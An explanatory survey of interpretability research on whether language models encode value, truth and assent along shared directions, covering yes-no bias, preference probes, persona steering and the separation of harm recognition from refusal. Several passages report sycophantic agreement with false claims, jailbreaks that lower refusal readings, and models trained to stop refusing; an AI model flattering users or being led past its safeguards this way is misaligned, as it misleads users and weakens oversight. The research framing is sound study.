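Suppose a model has separate directions for value (V), truth (T) and assent (A), each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. It supports statements whose content it represents as good, so supported and opposed statements differ along V + A. It answers "right" to true statements about letters, so these differ from false ones along T + A. V + A and T + A then have a cosine similarity of 1/2, entirely because they share A. This is not far below the 0.640 in Qwen2.5-14B.

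The readings would still agree perfectly. Truth and assent vary together in the letter task, so an axis that detects only assent gives the same ranking as one that also detects truth. Steering along V + A would also change answers about the alphabet, because it contains A. We would therefore expect Lu and colleagues' results on truth even if the model represents "good" and "true" separately.

In most of the models, the axis followed the model's answers more closely than the truth. Gemma-2-9B judged only 51% of the letter statements correctly, and readings along the axis predicted its answers with an AUC of 1.000 but the truth with an AUC of 0.706. Qwen2.5-72B was the exception, with an AUC of 0.938 for its answers and 0.999 for the truth, so assent alone can't explain the axis in every model.

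Mistral-7B also scored 51%, even though its readings usually ranked true statements above false ones (AUC 0.887). The readings also predicted the model's answers perfectly, so it must have given nearly all the statements the same answer. A model can therefore represent a difference between statements and still be strongly biased toward one answer.

### How wording and order change the answer

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated several sources of this bias in ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, using 20 moral dilemmas and about 1.35 million trials. A model with a settled view should answer "no" to "Do you oppose this?" if it answers "yes" to "Do you approve of this?" Let p₊ be the probability that it endorses an action when endorsing takes a "yes", and p₋ the probability when endorsing takes a "no". Huang calculates

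z = p₊ + p₋ − 1 and b = p₊ − p₋.

z measures how favorably the model rates the action, and b measures its bias toward answering "yes". If p₊ is 0.9 and p₋ is 0.5, z and b are both 0.4, so the model favors the action but is also biased toward answering "yes".

The pull could come from the word "yes" or from its place in the list of options. Huang therefore measured b with "yes" listed first and again with "no" listed first. Half the sum of the two values is the pull of the word, and half the difference is the pull of the first position. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning, b was −0.91 with "yes" first, of which −0.70 came from the word and −0.21 from the position. The pull was therefore towards both the word "no" and the last option.

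A model can also be biased toward an affirmative verdict, whatever word expresses it. To test this, Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with labels such as A and B and varied their meaning and order. GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning had almost no bias toward the word "yes" (−0.03), but its bias toward the affirmative verdict was 0.42 out of a maximum of 1. Swapping "approve" for "oppose" in yes-or-no questions would have missed this.

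These pulls matter most when a model is undecided. Huang models the two probabilities as

p± = σ((θ ± m)/s),

where σ is the logistic function, θ is the model's view on a scale from −1 to 1, m is the strength of the pull, and s is larger for less decisive models. With m = 0.2 and s = 0.3, the wording changes the probability of endorsement by 32 percentage points when θ is 0, but by only 6 when θ is 0.9.

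The direction of the bias can also depend on how the question is worded. *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026) found a preference for "no" on plain questions in all 48 combinations of model and language, but negating the question reversed the bias in 19 of them.

In Lu and colleagues' A/B task, A came first and always meant support. "Positive" and "right" also came first in the word and letter tasks. The ratings from 0 to 9 mentioned opposition first, so answer order can't fully explain an axis that appears in both versions, but a high rating still expresses agreement. Huang's results describe how other models behave, so they show that this confound is realistic but not how much it contributes to the axis.

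### A design that separates value, truth and assent

To separate "good" from "true" and "yes", a researcher needs statements of both good and bad news, with some of each true and some false. The researcher also needs questions for which "yes" is the correct answer for half of the true statements and half of the false ones.

| Statement | Outcome | Truth | "Is this true?" | "Is this false?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
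| Doctors eradicated smallpox | Good | True | Yes | No |
| The Titanic sank | Bad | True | Yes | No |
| The Titanic reached New York | Good | False | No | Yes |
| Smallpox still kills millions | Bad | False | No | Yes |

Outcome, truth and answer vary independently across the eight combinations of statement and question. Subtracting the average activation for bad outcomes from the average for good ones therefore gives a direction for outcome and cancels the effects of truth and answer, as long as the model answers correctly and the effects are additive. The same subtraction for true and false, and for "yes" and "no", gives the other two directions. The researcher would also have to vary the labels and their order, as Huang did.

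Steering would then test whether the directions have separate effects. If they do, steering along the value direction should change how good the model says it would have been for the Titanic to reach New York, but not whether it says the ship arrived. Free-text answers would help because the model would have no listed options to favour. In Huang's study, two other models classified such answers and agreed on 99.3% of those they both scored.

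Lu and colleagues' open-ended task used statements that offer a simpler test, such as "Unpaid internships should be banned". Supporting the ban means judging the internships bad, so pushing the axis up should reduce support for the ban if the axis encodes the value of the thing, and increase support if it encodes assent.

### Truth, negation and being asked

Researchers have used a similar design to separate truth from negation. As Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) recount in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, early studies in 2023 found that classifiers could tell true from false statements using a model's activations. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann then showed that one set of these classifiers failed on negated statements. Such a classifier may have learned whether a city and a country belong together, so it would also accept "Paris is not in France" as true.

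In 2024, Lennart Bürger and colleagues explained the failure with two directions. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) uses the same approach, writing each fact in a true and a false form, with and without negation. Subtracting the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones gives a direction t₁ for plain statements and t₂ for negated ones. The sum t₁ + t₂ keeps what marks truth in both kinds of statement, and t₁ − t₂ captures the part that reverses under negation. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) used a related method and found three directions in Llama-2, at right angles to each other, for truth, negation and whether the claim would be true without the "not".

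This separation develops as the model processes a statement. In Llama-3.1-8B, Poulis and colleagues found that a probe trained on plain statements misclassifies almost all negated ones in layers 4 to 10 but classifies them well in the middle layers.

They also compared probes trained on bare statements with probes trained after the question "Is the following correct?" For simple facts, the two kinds of probe found nearly perpendicular directions, while probes trained after differently worded questions were closely aligned. Asking the model for a verdict therefore changes the direction that best separates true from false. Lu and colleagues always asked for one, so their truth axis may largely represent the verdict the model is about to give.

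But right angles between probes can exaggerate such differences. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, measured how well a probe for one kind of truth worked on another. Ordinary cosine similarity accounted for 56% of the variation in the results. A version that weights each direction by how much the test activations vary along it accounted for 98%. This weighted version is the correlation between the probes' readings, the same measure that gave Lu and colleagues 0.964 and 0.995. It predicts whether one probe can replace another on a given set of examples, but it can't separate properties that always occur together in that set.

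Ying and colleagues' results suggest that truth is partly separate from value and agreement. In Llama-3.3-70B, probes for factual truth also identified correct moral verdicts. "This is wrong" is a correct verdict on a bad act, so the probes weren't just detecting approval. The same probes did little better than chance at detecting when the model gave up its own answer to agree with a user. A probe trained on all the kinds of truth and lying together worked well, so the model also has a more general truth direction.

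The representation of "good" isn't completely separate from those of "true" and "yes". Gilg and colleagues' preference probe also separates true statements from false ones. In *Not One Belief* (2026), the output of a truth probe on Qwen2.5-7B tracked whichever answer the model kept.

### Agreement without praise

Language models can represent praise separately from agreement, which suggests that "good" and "yes" do not always share one axis. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) compared difference-of-means directions for praising the user, agreeing with a user's correct claim, and agreeing with an incorrect one. In Qwen3-30B, the praise direction had a cosine similarity below 0.2 with both agreement directions throughout. The two agreement directions had a similarity of about 0.99 with each other in the early layers but only 0.07 by layer 25.

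Steering one behaviour also had little effect on the others. Averaged over layers, steering Qwen3-30B toward agreement with false claims changed how often it agreed with them by 16.6 percentage points, while the largest change in the other two behaviours averaged 1.0 point. Steering toward praise changed praise by 9.3 points and agreement by at most 0.4 points on average.

This is good evidence against a single axis for everything positive. But praising a user is a style of reply, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model's evaluation of a policy or a food is separate from its agreement.

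Steering along a direction can also affect one behaviour more than another even when the direction isn't specific to that behaviour. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) found distinct sets of directions for sycophantic and factual agreement. Its steering direction overlapped almost equally with both sets, but steering reduced sycophantic agreement far more than factual agreement. Perhaps the model was less certain when it agreed sycophantically, which in Huang's formula would make the same push more effective.

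### Logical validity and plausibility

Two judgments about different things can share a direction. An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, even when the conclusion is false. "All canines are cats; all canines are dogs; so some dogs are cats" is valid but implausible. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, tested ten models on 1,280 arguments, half with true conclusions.

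Here is how often Qwen2.5-32B judged validity correctly without writing out its reasoning.

| Argument | Plausible conclusion | Implausible conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100% | 60.9% |
| Invalid | 67.5% | 98.0% |

Plausibility helped by 39.1 points when the argument was valid and hurt by 30.5 points when it was invalid. The content effect is the average of the two, 0.348 as a fraction, and would be zero if plausibility had no influence.

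The researchers computed one direction from the model's "valid" and "invalid" answers and another from its "true" and "false" answers when it judged the conclusions alone. In Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-14B, the two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.48–0.64 in the layers where steering worked well. As controls, the researchers computed directions for whether a request is harmless and whether one category includes another. Their cosine similarity to the validity direction was between −0.17 and 0.13, so not every two-way classification produces this overlap. The harmlessness result also suggests that favourable verdicts don't all share a strong common direction.

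However, "valid" and "true" are both ways of saying that something is correct, and the researchers took the activations just before the answer, so the overlap could come from similar answers as well as from a confusion between logic and fact.

Steering shows that the overlap affects both judgments. In nine of the ten models, adding or subtracting one judgment's direction in at least one layer reversed more than 75% of the model's answers on the other judgment. Across 57 combinations of model and prompt, a 0.1 increase in similarity between the two directions was associated with an increase of about 0.06 in the content effect.

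To reduce the content effect, Bertolazzi and colleagues subtracted the average activation in the plausibility task from the average in the validity task, then added 1.5 times the difference to the model's activations while it judged validity. In Qwen2.5-32B, this lowered the effect from 0.348 to 0.072 by spreading errors more evenly between plausible and implausible conclusions, but accuracy only rose from 81.6% to 82.2%. The edit adds the same vector to every activation, so the two directions still overlap at that layer. The researchers also chose the layer based on its results, which may make the method look more effective than it is.

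Asking Qwen2.5-32B to reason step by step worked better, lowering the content effect to 0.096 and raising accuracy to 94.6%. Across the ten models, step-by-step reasoning reduced the content effect without significantly changing the similarity between the directions. A model can therefore keep two judgments separate in its answers even when their directions overlap just before it answers.

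## Does the reading change when the evaluation changes and the thing does not?

A probe that separates kind acts from cruel ones might respond to their value or to some descriptive quality that kind acts share. One way to tell which is to keep the thing the same and change how the model values it. Suppose a maths problem about cheese gets a high score from the probe when the prompt tells the model to love cheese, and a low score when it tells the model to hate cheese. The problem's text is the same both times, so it can't explain the difference.

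The change in the reading could still come from the rest of the prompt, which now contains a sentence about loving or hating cheese. So a good experiment also has to check whether an ordinary representation of the whole text would produce the same change.

Gilg and colleagues ran the most thorough tests of this kind. They call a direction evaluative only if it predicts what the model prefers, its reading of a task changes when the model's preference for that task changes, and steering along it changes what the model chooses.

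### Turning choices into scores

To train such a probe, researchers need a number for how much the model favours each option. Gilg and colleagues took their method from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, who asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a set of 500. The outcomes included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the legal right to own property. In their model, the utility of an outcome x varies from one choice to the next around an average μ(x), with variance σ²(x). The probability of choosing x over y is then

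P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. If three outcomes have averages of 0, 1 and 2 and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should pick the better of two neighbours 84% of the time and prefer the top outcome to the bottom one 98% of the time. No set of averages can fit a model that usually picks x over y, y over z and z over x, so a good fit shows that the choices are consistent.

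Mazeika and colleagues also trained linear probes to predict these utilities from activations, and the probes were more accurate in larger models. But the probes compared different outcomes, so they could have relied on what kind of outcome each one was.

Gilg and colleagues had the model choose tasks instead of outcomes, and it had to complete the task it chose. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) imposed the same requirement on 20 models and found that more capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences.

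A utility of this kind summarises a model's choices but may not motivate its other behaviour. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities that predicted 94% of held-out choices in seven models. They then told each model that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if its essay, abstract, incident report or translation won a competition. Judges preferred the work done for a high-utility outcome 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. When the models were instead urged to try hard, judges preferred the resulting work 76.8% of the time.

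### Predicting preferences for new tasks

The 6,000 tasks came from real chat logs, general instructions, competition mathematics, harmful requests and prompts in which values conflict. Gilg and colleagues used 4,000 to fit the probe, 1,000 to choose a setting and 1,000 to test the probe. The probe's input was the activation at the marker that ends the user's turn. Each prompt contained only one task, so the probe could use information about that task but not about the alternatives.

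On new tasks, the probe's predicted utilities correlated with the measured ones at 0.867 in Gemma-3-27B and 0.943 in Qwen-3.5-122B. When the researchers left each of the 14 topics out of training in turn and tested the probe on it, the correlations were 0.834 and 0.872, so the probe must use more than a list of favourite topics.

The direction isn't mainly a detector of harmful requests either. When the researchers removed the dataset of harmful requests and refitted everything for Gemma, the new direction had a cosine similarity of 0.959 with the original. Removing the general instructions changed the direction most, lowering the similarity to 0.705.

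Much of the prediction may still come from descriptive content. To estimate how much, the researchers trained another probe on the output of a text encoder, a network that summarises a text's content as a single vector. The encoder never chooses or performs tasks. Its probe still learned to predict the same utilities, but less well than the probes on Gemma and Qwen, especially on topics left out of training.

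The size of the gap depends on the encoder. An earlier forum report on the project, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, used a small encoder with 22 million parameters. Its predictions for left-out topics correlated at only 0.35 with Gemma's utilities, compared with 0.82 for the probe on Gemma. A reader objected that this encoder was too weak to be a fair baseline. A much larger one came close to the 0.63 that the author had obtained from Gemma before its instruction training. A description of a task therefore predicts a good deal of how much the model favours it.

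### Loving cheese and hating maths

For the simplest test with fixed tasks, the researchers chose eight topics, including cheese, cats and gardening. They added prompts such as "you adore cheese" or "you hate cheese" and recorded the changes in the probe's score for each task and in how often the model chose it. For tasks about the topic in the prompt, the two changes correlated at about 0.95.

A high correlation is easy to get with this design. Every "adore" prompt should raise both numbers and every "hate" prompt should lower both, so a probe that detected only the type of prompt would do well. A harder test used prompts that expressed opposing attitudes toward two parts of the same task, such as "You love cheese; you find math tedious" with a maths problem about cheese. Across 48 such conditions, the correlation was still 0.88.

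The forum report also remeasured the model's utilities under the simple prompts. The new utilities had a correlation of just 0.11 with the old ones, but the original probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.63 with the new ones. A probe that still tracked the model's usual preferences could not have done this well.

The smallest change altered one sentence in a ten-sentence biography. The character is fascinated by TED talks on AI in one version and finds them painfully dull in the other. In comparisons of the two versions, the probe ranked the matching task first out of 50 in 36 of 40 cases on Gemma and 26 of 28 on Qwen.

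A descriptive probe could respond to this edit, because the sentence is part of the text. A network could record that the character finds the talks dull as a fact about the character, just as a reader can know a villain's tastes without sharing them. Gilg and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that a descriptive probe should not respond to the edit. The biography test does show that the task alone doesn't determine the reading. To find out whether the reading reflects more than a fact about a character, we have to test whether it affects the model's choices.

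### Harmful tasks under an evil persona

A persona is a character the model plays, set by a prompt or by training. Without a persona prompt, chat models act as a helpful assistant. One test used a prompt describing Damien Kross, who enjoys cruelty and is disgusted by constructive work.

The researchers took 500 harmful requests and had a language model write a harmless request on the same topic for each. They followed each request with a reply that fulfilled it, as if the probed model had written it, and read the probe at the end. The table shows the average probe score for harmful requests minus the average for harmless ones in Gemma.

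| Persona | Preference vector | Text encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | −4.52 | −3.23 |
| Evil | +1.15 | −1.01 |

Only the preference vector's gap reversed, although the text encoder received the same conversations, including the persona prompt. Another persona, which claims to have subjective experiences, reduced the gap without reversing it, so the reversal depends on which persona is used.

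The encoder result rules out the simple explanation that any good summary of the conversation would reverse once someone fitted it to the model's usual preferences. The encoder can reverse, though, because its gap between true and false statements changed sign when a prompt told the model that it must lie.

But the encoder's gap also shrank under the evil persona, by 69%. The preference vector's gap moved by 125% of its original size, which reversed its sign. The two therefore differ in degree, and part of the change can be recovered from the text alone. Gilg and colleagues also point out that a probe trained to predict utilities may pick up evaluative information from the encoder, so the encoder probe may not be a purely descriptive baseline.

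The encoder's failure also can't rule out descriptive features that Gemma represents and the encoder doesn't. One such feature could be whether a reply is in character. A helpful reply is in character for the assistant and a harmful one is in character for Damien Kross, so readings along a direction for being in character would reverse when the persona changes, even if the direction didn't represent either reply as good.

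The reversal also occurred only in Gemma, and only at the end of the reply. At the end of the user's request, the gap between harmful and benign tasks narrowed in both models but didn't change sign. The same was true in Qwen after the reply. If the model had come to value the harmful task itself, we'd expect some evidence of that when it reads the request.

### Valuing a thing or valuing one's own answer

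Another experiment suggests why the position matters. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) looked for a direction in Qwen3-8B that tracks whether the model's current approach is likely to succeed. They generated 300 conversations in which a model has to guess a hidden rule for rewriting paragraphs, such as including a dash. The direction is the average activation just after the model satisfies the rule minus the average just before.

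They then trained 50 copies of the model to pick a particular word, such as "grapefruit", from short lists of unrelated words. This changed the model's preferences but not the words themselves. That word had the highest reading of the options in 21% of trials before training, which is about chance, and in 36.2% afterwards. The reading also rose when the word appeared in ordinary sentences written as the model's own reply, about 25 times as much as it did for words the model hadn't learned to prefer.

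The word's reading rose this way only in the model's replies, not in the user's list of options, and steering the word in that list didn't make the model pick it more often. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the direction reflects the model's confidence in what it is doing, not how desirable the word is.

The evil persona's result could have a similar explanation. After a harmful reply, a high score might mean the model is succeeding at the role it is playing. The cheese and biography tests are better evidence that the preference vector evaluates tasks, because their readings come from the request, before the model has done anything.

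### Steering a choice from 1% to 99%

The preference vector also succeeds where the value axis fails, at least in Gemma. Gilg and colleagues showed the model two tasks and, at layer 23, added the vector to the activations of one task's words and subtracted it from the other's. Across 150 pairs, each shown in both orders, the probability of choosing the steered task rose from about 0.01 at a strength of −0.06 times the average activation length to about 0.99 at +0.06. Random directions of the same length had no effect.

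Steering only one of the two tasks had about half the effect. When both tasks were benign, pushing one down was enough to make the model avoid it, but pushing one up did little to make the model choose it. The researchers suggest this is because the model already rates most ordinary tasks near the top of its scale.

The range of strengths needs some caution because the researchers settled on 0.06 after looking at the results. They chose the layer using a separate set of 50 pairs, but 38 of the 150 test pairs contained at least one task from that set. These choices are unlikely to explain an effect this large, but the exact endpoints probably overstate it somewhat.

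Steering hardly worked on Qwen-3.5-122B. Qwen's probe predicted utilities better than Gemma's did, but the largest change in the probability of choosing a task was 0.06, and much stronger steering didn't help. This was a pilot with ten pairs at six layers. Qwen routes each token through only some of its components, which may make it harder to steer by changing one layer.

Deleting the vector from every token in Gemma had almost no effect either, and the model made the same choice as before in 98–99% of pairs. Deleting a random direction changed more choices, leaving only 75–96% the same. This is odd, since deleting random directions had little effect in the sentiment experiments. Perhaps a few entries in Gemma's activations are very large, and random directions include some of them while a fitted probe gives them little weight.

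The intact choices suggest that other directions also carry the information. When the researchers deleted the probe's direction from stored activations and trained a new probe on what remained, the new probe predicted utilities almost as well as the first for familiar topics, but far worse for left-out topics. The remaining directions seem to encode which tasks the model prefers within a topic, whereas the deleted direction captures something common to many topics.

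### Why the earlier steering effect was weak

The effect in the forum report was much smaller. Steering changed the probability of choosing a task by about 17 percentage points, and the author called the evidence for a causal role weak. Both studies used Gemma-3-27B and steered the two tasks in opposite directions, so the difference in their results needs an explanation.

The choice of layer is the most likely cause. The forum report used the direction fitted at layer 31, where prediction worked best. Gilg and colleagues later tried 20 layers and found that steering worked mainly between layers 17 and 26, and best at layer 23. Prediction was best at layer 32, beyond that range.

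A further experiment helps explain the timing. The researchers took the activation at the end of the user's turn from a prompt listing the same two tasks in the opposite order and pasted it into the original prompt. Doing this at a single layer between 28 and 34 reversed most choices, but doing it before layer 25 or after layer 34 reversed almost none. The model seems to evaluate the tasks in the middle layers, then collect its choice at the last token. By layer 31, it may be too late for changes to the tasks' own activations to have much effect.

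The pasted activation carried information about both the task and its position. Pasting at every layer reversed 84% of choices when the two tasks stayed the same, and 31% when the researchers replaced both with unrelated ones. In the second case, the activation could only have carried over something like "choose the second option".

The forum report also used different pairs. The model's choice wasn't settled on any of the 300, and on some it favoured whichever task came first. Steering a task's value might do little to overcome a preference for position. The steering was also weaker, with the biggest effect at a strength of 0.03.

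In the forum report, when the model had to rate a single task instead of choosing between two, steering at the task's words had no noticeable effect on its rating. Steering at the start of the model's turn raised ratings from mostly "bad" to between "neutral" and "good". If the vector at the task's words represented how good the task is, we might expect changing it to affect both choices and ratings. But these tests also used the direction from layer 31, so the edit may again have come too late.

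### Does the vector track value or obedience?

A persona prompt is also an instruction, so a model given the evil prompt might score harmful tasks higher because the prompt calls for them. In that case, the preference vector would track compliance with the prompt.

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found reversals that make such a change plausible. They trained a probe on Gemma-3-27B to separate ethical from unethical answers to yes-or-no questions. When they told the model that it was "opposite day" and gave it a few examples of reversed answers, the probe scored the unethical answers higher. A probe for factual answers also reversed. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that such probes may track the behaviour the model treats as correct in context, which is usually ethical or factual.

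The preference vector behaves similarly. In Gemma, it normally separates true statements from false ones by 1.9 standard deviations, but the gap became −1.84 when the model played a compulsive liar. In the prompt, that persona is disgusted by accuracy, so the reversal could reflect either a new preference or a new idea of what the role requires.

Gilg and colleagues reply that they trained the probe without any persona prompt, though they admit that compliance could still correlate with the assistant's preferences. They also report that moving the evil prompt to an earlier turn made little difference to steering, which still changed the probability of choosing a task from about 0.10 to 0.90.

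They put more weight on steering the evil persona toward benign tasks. Adding the vector to a benign task's words made the model choose that task, against the persona prompt. They argue that if the vector simply increased obedience to the prompt, it should have favoured the harmful task wherever they added it. This counts against a general push to obey, but it doesn't rule out a more local signal. If the vector represented "this is the task I'm supposed to do", adding it to a task's words would also make the model choose that task.

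The conflicting prompts are better evidence. "You love cheese; you find math tedious" doesn't determine whether the model should choose a maths problem about cheese, yet the probe's scores followed the model's choices. If the probe were reading a record of the instructions, that record would have to include how the model weighs them against each other, which would make it hard to distinguish from a preference.

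A reader of the forum report suggested that the probe might instead detect what is likely to appear in the model's answer. The author replied that the probe was fitted on prompts with only one task. The model does almost all of these tasks and refuses the rest, so a signal for what is about to appear should barely vary among ordinary tasks. But this reply only addresses how the probe was fitted. Steering might still work by making one of two tasks more prominent, which Gilg and colleagues accept they haven't ruled out.

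Asking the model which of the two tasks it would rather skip would help show whether the vector encodes value or prominence. Adding the vector to a task should make the model less likely to name that task if the vector encodes value, and more likely if it encodes prominence.

### One vector for several characters

If the preference vector represents "good according to whoever is speaking", a probe trained on the assistant should also predict other characters' preferences. Gilg and colleagues tested the probe on six personas, including a mathematician, a slacker and a contrarian. As a baseline, they used the correlation between each persona's utilities and the assistant's, which is about what a probe would achieve if it always predicted the assistant's preferences.

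The probe beat that baseline for every persona. The evil persona's utilities correlated at −0.146 with the assistant's, but the probe's predictions from the evil persona's activations correlated at +0.243 with the evil persona's own utilities. In the forum report, the corresponding figure for Damien Kross was −0.16, so transfer to this character is fragile as well as weak. An earlier abstract by Gilg and colleagues described the representation as "largely shared across personas", but the later version says only that some preference information transfers.

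The probes are also strongly biased toward the persona they were trained on, so much of the reading stays the same when the persona changes and the task does not. In 30 pairings of personas other than the assistant, a probe's predictions had an average correlation of 0.67 with the utilities of the persona it was trained on, and 0.43 with those of the persona the model was playing.

We'd expect this if each probe combines value with descriptive features, as in the earlier example where every poison was bad. Training on several personas breaks the link between value and description, because the slacker hates the proofs that the mathematician loves. With the number of training tasks fixed at 2,000, using four training personas instead of one raised the average correlation on new personas from 0.49 to 0.71.

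Probes transfer less reliably to personas instilled by training. In a small Llama model, the assistant's probe beat the baseline for all eleven characters that other researchers had created by further training. But when Gilg and colleagues trained Qwen-3.5-122B to be a sadist, the assistant's probe had a correlation of −0.10 with the sadist's utilities. A probe trained on the sadist's activations had a correlation of 0.71 with the sadist's utilities and 0.05 with the assistant's, so the sadist's preferences were still readable, but along a different direction.

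## Is recognising harm separate from refusing?

Chat models usually decline harmful requests, but a model could also decline a request it encodes as harmless or comply with one it encodes as harmful. A refusal alone therefore doesn't show that the model encodes the request as harmful.

Suppose a user asks how to kill a Python process. The model has to identify what the request is about, which is stopping a computer program. It may also assess whether the answer could hurt anyone, and it has to answer or decline. If it declines, it may have misinterpreted "kill", or it may have correctly classified the request as harmless but declined because similar wording often led to refusals in its training. The user would see the same refusal in both cases.

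*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) tied refusal in chat models to one direction in their activations. Researchers often assumed that this direction also measured harmfulness. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) complicates the single-direction account of refusal. It reports different directions for eleven kinds of refusal and non-compliance, though steering along any of them has similar effects.

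### What the model's mistakes reveal

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tested whether recognising harm is separate from refusing in chat models from the Llama-2, Llama-3 and Qwen2 families. They read the activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the prompt template, the fixed markers that follow the request and signal that the model should reply. By either token, the model has read the whole request.

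At each token, the researchers located two clusters of activations, one for harmful requests that the model refused and one for harmless requests that it answered. These clusters differ in both harmfulness and refusal, so the distance between them could reflect either or both. The model's mistakes help separate the two, because a harmful request that it answers matches the first cluster in content but the second in outcome, and a harmless request that it refuses does the reverse.

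The mistakes were closer to requests of the same harmfulness at the end of the request, and closer to requests that had received the same response at the end of the template. Zhao and colleagues also checked neighbouring tokens, and only the last token of the request sorted both kinds of mistake by harmfulness in all the models.

The researchers point out another possible explanation for the second result. Activations at the end of the template might still reflect harmfulness if the model answered some harmful requests because it had misjudged them. These activations may also partly reflect the first words of the coming reply, such as an apology. The researchers had to steer the model with each direction to find out what it does.

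### Making "No" the answer for harmless requests

Steering along either direction makes the models refuse harmless requests, so counting refusals can't show whether the directions differ. Zhao and colleagues designed a task in which a judgment of harm and a refusal should lead to opposite answers. They described a user's request and asked, "Could this user prompt cause harm?" The model had to answer "Certainly" if the request could cause harm and "No" otherwise.

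| The user wants to make | Steering | Answer before | Answer after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cake | Toward harmful | No | Certainly |
| A cake | Toward refusal | No | No |
| A bomb | Away from harmful | Certainly | No |
| A bomb | Toward refusal | Certainly | No |

The results are good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects the model's judgment. The direction makes the model say "Certainly" when asked whether a cake is harmful, but "Sorry" when asked for a cake recipe. A change in how harmful the request seems to the model would explain both answers, whereas a push toward particular words couldn't.

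The evidence about the refusal direction is weaker. Steering toward refusal produces "No" for the bomb as well as the cake, so the direction seems to favour negative words whatever the question. If so, the unchanged answer about the cake doesn't show that the model's judgment stayed the same, because the push toward "No" could have hidden a small increase in judged harm. Swapping the labels, as Huang did with "yes" and "no", would help. If "No" meant harmful and "Certainly" meant harmless, a direction that only favours negative words would make the model label the cake harmful.

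A reader of the paper's forum summary objected that answering "No" is different from declining to answer. The researchers replied that they use "refusal" to describe the direction's effect, which may be to produce words that models typically use when refusing. They consider it an open question whether models represent the idea of declining at all. If the prompt didn't require one of the two answers, they would expect the steered model to sometimes ignore the question and decline.

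The effect of the harmfulness direction also varies between models. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, steered two other models and reversed 33% of Qwen2.5-14B's judgments and 23% of Llama-3.1-8B's. But in a follow-up on Llama that controlled the size of the push and compared the harmfulness direction with random directions, no judgments reversed, and the harmfulness direction pushed the answers toward "safe".

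### Harm stays readable when the model complies

If judging harm is separate from refusing, researchers should be able to read harmfulness in models that don't refuse. Zhao and colleagues found that training a model to accept harmful requests barely changed its harmfulness reading. For some jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusals), the refusal reading was low while the harmfulness reading stayed high.

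Zhao and colleagues used the harmfulness reading to build a detector. On Qwen2, it correctly classified 75% of jailbreak prompts that relied on persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe content. They also report that the detector did well on harmless requests that the models had refused.

Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, tested 12 models with 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters. They came from four families, each with a version without chat training, a chat version, and a chat version that third parties had modified to stop it refusing. A direction fitted to 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts separated the two kinds with an average AUC of 0.982, and AUC differed by at most 0.003 between the versions with and without refusal. Harmfulness was just as readable in the versions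 without chat training, so a model doesn't need to learn to refuse in order to represent it.

These scores could have reflected punctuation instead of harm, because the main set of harmful prompts always ended in a full stop and the harmless ones almost never did. Checking for the full stop alone gave an AUC above 0.99. Llorente-Saguer removed the final punctuation and also tested the direction on prompts from other collections, including harmless ones that superficially resemble harmful requests. The lowest average AUC for any pairing of collections was 0.961.

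A similar gap between recognising and refusing occurs with impossible questions, such as one asking for the cotangent of −540°, which is undefined. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* describes models with a direction in their activations that separates impossible questions from answerable ones. The models often answer the impossible ones anyway.

### Why the angle is weak evidence

In Llama-2, the harmfulness and refusal directions have a cosine similarity of only about 0.1. This is weaker evidence that the two are separate than it looks, partly because the directions come from different tokens. Llorente-Saguer derived two directions from the same layer and the same prompts, one using all the tokens of the request and the other using only the last token of the template. They were about 73 degrees apart, even though both separated harmful prompts from harmless ones almost perfectly.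 Removing one direction left the other almost intact.

Llorente-Saguer concludes that the direction a probe finds depends on how the researcher reads the activations, and that these measurements can't show whether the two directions reflect one feature or two. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* adds that changing one direction can affect another even when the two are at right angles. The reply-inversion task is therefore better evidence than the angle that recognising harm and refusing are separate.

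### Different directions for different kinds of harm

The harmfulness reading depends less on language than on the kind of harm. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) studied a model that handles English and several Indian languages. Harm was easiest to read near the middle of the network, where a probe had trouble identifying the request's language. The change in activations that accompanied refusal was nearly at right angles to the harm direction in every language. This separation may explain how a model can detect harm about equally well in several languages but refuse more reliably in some.

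But Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions varied from one category of risk to another, while refusal directions were more consistent. We might expect this, since refusing is much the same whatever the topic, while violence and breaches of privacy cause very different kinds of harm. The harmfulness reading therefore depends partly on what the request is about. Lowering it along a direction found with violent requests might leave the reading for a privacy violation unchanged.

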